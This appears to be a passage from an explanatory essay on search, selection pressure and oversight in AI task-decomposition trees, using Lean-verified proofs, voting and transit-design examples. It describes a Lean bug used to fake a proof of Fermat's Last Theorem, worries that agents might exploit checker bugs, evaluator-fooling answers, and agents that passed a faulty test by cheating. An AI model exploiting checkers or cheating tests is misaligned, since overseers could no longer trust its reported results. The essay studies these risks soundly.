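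The puzzle about distances in a network shows that even a simple task may involve some search. To find the first step of a route, the program that stands in for the human gets two suggestions and checks whether each is next to the starting point. If both are, it asks which is closer to the destination and keeps that one. This search over two candidates applies only one bit of selection pressure, but training repeats it many times, which can produce good routes.

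These puzzles came with a program that could split them. Ought tested whether people could split harder questions, but ended its experiments in 2019 without showing that they reliably could.

Language models have since carried out much longer tasks with known steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, so a model that averages one mistake per 1,000 moves has practically no chance of finishing without an error. Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, which saw only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system completed the puzzle without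 a mistake.

It did this by voting. For each move, the system collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and a single wrong answer has the rest, the right one wins with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If each vote has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong and the winning move must lead by k = 3 votes, the wrong move wins about once in a billion moves, so a run of a million moves fails about one time in 1,000. For a given reliability, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

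The formula treats errors as independent, but the model repeatedly made mistakes on some positions, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues threw out answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since the reasoning behind these had often gone wrong. After this, the first two votes on a move were less often both wrong.

Voting puts almost no selection pressure on the answers. If the right move is already 99.9% likely, voting can make it at most about 1.001 times as likely, which even a very strict limit would allow. For the same reason, voting can't replace search on hard steps. If the right answer comes up one time in ten and a particular wrong answer two times in ten, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

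The steps also have to be small. When one call produces many moves, two calls rarely return the same sequence. Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that a model that gets 99% of moves right would cost more than 10,000 times as much to run with 1,000 moves per call as with one.

The experiment provides little evidence about finding a strategy, because the prompt supplied one. Models also suggest that strategy most often for this puzzle, so splitting the task didn't require a rare insight. Meyerson and colleagues treat finding good decompositions automatically as a separate open problem.

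A more varied example came in November 2026, when the company Axiom Math translated the Stacks Project, a mathematical reference work of about 7,654 pages, into 16 million lines of Lean. According to Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the company gave its agents a loose hierarchy, within which they found many of their own tasks. Mathematicians had already spent two decades dividing the subject into theorems that build on one another, and Lean could check each piece. The agents could therefore try a proof as many times as needed without making the evaluator less reliable.

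### Tasks whose answers a computer can check exactly

Formal proof is the clearest case in which a tree can use strong search. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's Claude after about six weeks of work. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work produced more than 250,000 pages. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too long for any person to check by reading, but the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

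Lean's kernel is a small program that checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms by fixed rules. It rejects a false proof no matter how persuasive it is. If a checker is perfect, a search can't return a wrong answer that fools it, however many candidates the search generates.

Proof checkers are software and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that the security company found with the help of GPT-5.6. When a program tried to extract one byte of a text from an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition returned an empty text, but its compiled code returned the whole text. Together, the two results "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a few lines were then enough to make Lean appear to accept Fermat's Last Theorem.

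The bug was outside the kernel, and the trick can be detected because it adds an extra axiom to the list of axioms a proof depends on. That list matters for the Riemann proof, which used a version of Lean with this bug. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that the proof's main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

People also found bugs in the kernel itself in 2026. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, reports that some users began to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. He calls this worry theoretical because he has not seen an agent try it without being told to. He addressed the worry by building con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound.

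The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists con-leche among several checkers that accepted the proof. Different people wrote the checkers in different programming languages, so they are much less likely to share a flaw than copies of one model. They read an inert export of the proof, so any malicious code hidden in the original files could not run. This addresses the risk of outputs that corrupt their readers. A node in a tree could receive only the verdict, not the text that the search produced.

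An exact checker still can't verify that a formal statement means what people intended, as the lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* stresses. Lean, for example, defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers. Someone who forgets this can write a statement that looks like a famous conjecture but is much easier to prove. A search over both statements and proofs will tend to find such mistakes.

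The Riemann proof avoids this problem because people had fixed the formal statement in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) published a formal statement of the hypothesis 16 months before Alpöge's announcement. Experts had vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

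A valid formal proof also doesn't show that the accompanying explanation is correct. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof differed from the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. But a tree that passed the paper upwards because Lean had accepted the code would pass on an unchecked argument.

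People may also want an answer to help them understand the problem, as well as to be true. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Lean can't score how much a proof teaches its readers, so a search for an enlightening proof would again depend on fallible judgement.

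### Tasks that people have to judge

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, which show what happens when only some answers have an exact check. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also corrected 14 others.

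Three withdrawals out of 722 is not many, and Andrew Sutherland, the mathematician who logged the checks on the Riemann proof, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. But early withdrawals reflect only the errors found quickly. The model also failed on thousands of other problems, which OpenAI did not publish. For results without a Lean proof, selecting the apparent successes from so many attempts favours arguments that look right.

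Most important decisions can't be checked mechanically the way Lean checks a proof. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system, where nobody will know for about ten years which was better. A tree can still split the comparison into ordinary questions about routes, building costs and disruption, and a person can weigh the answers. Comparing two designs this way requires no search, but if planners want the best of a million, each comparison adds to the selection pressure on the same fallible judgements.

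How much a limit on search reduces the quality of a design task's results depends on whether a good design is enough. If design quality is normally distributed, a tree that searches 100 designs still gets about half of the improvement over the mean that it would get from searching a million. If the evaluator is fallible, some of the additional improvement from the larger search would reflect the evaluator's errors rather than better designs. But if a design is useless unless it is at least 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, only about one in 300,000 is good enough, and a search through 100 designs finds one about once in 3,000 attempts.

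Splitting the work into steps would help only if someone found the right steps. Saunders worried for this reason that imitation might need a search for approval to improve on human decompositions, since a way of splitting up a problem is itself an answer that somebody has to evaluate. In the six-step example, suppose an ordinary person thinks of the right six steps once in 10,000 attempts. The 50 tries at each step are useless until the right steps are found, and a 0.01-quantilizer would find them at most once in 100 attempts.

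Exact checking can make it easier to search for a good decomposition for some problems. Designers could try many ways of splitting up theorems and keep the one that leads to the most Lean-checked proofs on new problems. For transit systems, which have no such check, they would have to ask people which decomposition seems to give the best advice, and a search would favour decompositions that lead to convincing advice, whether or not it is good.

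### Skills that people can't put into words

Some abilities are ordinary for a person but hard to split into pieces. Christiano discusses someone who has learned to translate from French by seeing many examples. This person may be able to access what they have learned only by translating, so they can't explain it as a series of small steps.

Under meta-execution, no node reads the whole sentence, and the translation gets worse. After enough rounds of amplification, the system may know no French and be able to suggest only something like consulting a dictionary. Christiano was willing to accept this loss. He hoped the system could learn to use outside help, including human translators, while weighing the benefits against the risk of trusting them. The important question for him, which he left open, was whether enough of these restricted nodes could together become arbitrarily capable or would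 get stuck at some level.

Image recognition has a similar problem. A node under low-bandwidth oversight can see only about 6 to 24 pixels in 16 shades of grey, which is far too few to recognize a cat. Christiano's small debates about pictures suggested to him that a tree could still recognize one by working up from single pixels to lines, then ears, and finally the whole cat.

However, the debaters had seen the whole picture and knew which lines to point to. Without that guidance, a tree would have to work out which groups of pixels form a useful line, then which lines form an ear. Saunders mentioned searching over possible solutions as one way to recover the lost performance. A restriction that protects nodes from dangerous inputs can therefore increase the need for search, which is also dangerous.

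Alex Zhu chose a more extreme skill in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan wrote down nearly 3,900 results, almost all of them correct, and often could not explain where they came from. In one well-known story, a friend gave him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The task was to find n and a house x such that the house numbers to the left of x have the same sum as those to its right. Ramanujan immediately replied with a continued fraction, a formula of nested fractions, that solved every puzzle of this type.

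A tree could easily solve the original puzzle. The condition reduces to x² = n(n + 1)/2, and trying every n from 50 to 500 gives one solution, n = 288 and x = 204. Anyone can confirm that the house numbers below 204 and those above it each add up to 20,706. But checking these 451 cases does not suggest Ramanujan's general formula.

Zhu's argument concerns a strong version of the goal for HCH, in which it must know everything that another AI system knows. Suppose that system proves theorems with intuitions like Ramanujan's. Zhu thought people who reason in explicit verbal steps could verify its results, as mathematicians have done with most of Ramanujan's. But he saw no reason to think they could reproduce the intuitions behind those results, and he knew of no mathematician since Ramanujan who reasoned the same way.

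One commenter replied that HCH could study the theorem prover, work out why its methods succeed, and then reason in the same way. The commenter found this plausible but possibly very demanding. Untangling an opaque algorithm might require new mathematical theory, and the effort could grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the computation. A less demanding option from the same discussion is to limit the effort the tree spends understanding each computation and flag whatever it still can't explain. That may be safe, but the tree would probably also flag reasoning like Ramanujan's.

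For theorems, the tree doesn't need to reproduce the intuition. It can let an intuitive system search for a proof, then check it. Zhu's objection matters more when no exact check exists. If a system with equally mysterious intuitions recommends an economic policy, an evaluator that doesn't know what the system knows may be unable to tell a brilliant recommendation from a harmful one.

### Why users may drop the limit

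When a limited tree can't find an answer, the failure itself is harmless, but it encourages users to get around the limit by asking again. Suppose that a node uses q = 0.01 on a problem with a one-in-a-million solution. It will fail at least 9,999 times out of 10,000. Each reply searches about 100 candidates, so a user who asks 10,000 times and keeps the most impressive reply has searched about a million, even though every node followed its rule. If one ordinary answer in a million is a fooling one that gets the top score, the chance that at least one appears among the replies is 63%, the same as it was without any limit.

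Users may also ask for a smaller q. Going from 0.01 to 0.001 allows ten times as many correct answers of this kind and ten times as many fooling ones. The harm is harder to see than the benefit, because a fooling answer looks like a success until something goes wrong. The system could seem to improve in the user's records while half of its apparent successes are false.

OpenAI's manuscripts show how a strict rule can seem to sacrifice a lot. If the company had published only results with a Lean proof, it would have held back more than half of the main results, and most of those are probably correct or repairable. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. The three withdrawn papers did little damage because readers can discard a bad proof, but the same impatience with a transit system could do much more harm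 because a city can't discard one as easily.

Designers can reduce this pressure by matching the limit to the evaluator. A node could search freely for a proof of a statement that people have fixed and vetted, but compare only a few dozen candidates when a person has to judge them. A node that fails could report whether it lacked a way to split the problem, a way to check the steps, or a skill, so that users can supply what is missing instead of removing the limit. Designers would have to be strict about which checks count as exact. Software tests should not count, even though they run automatically and give a clear verdict, because the agents in Vaid's experiments passed a faulty test by cheating.
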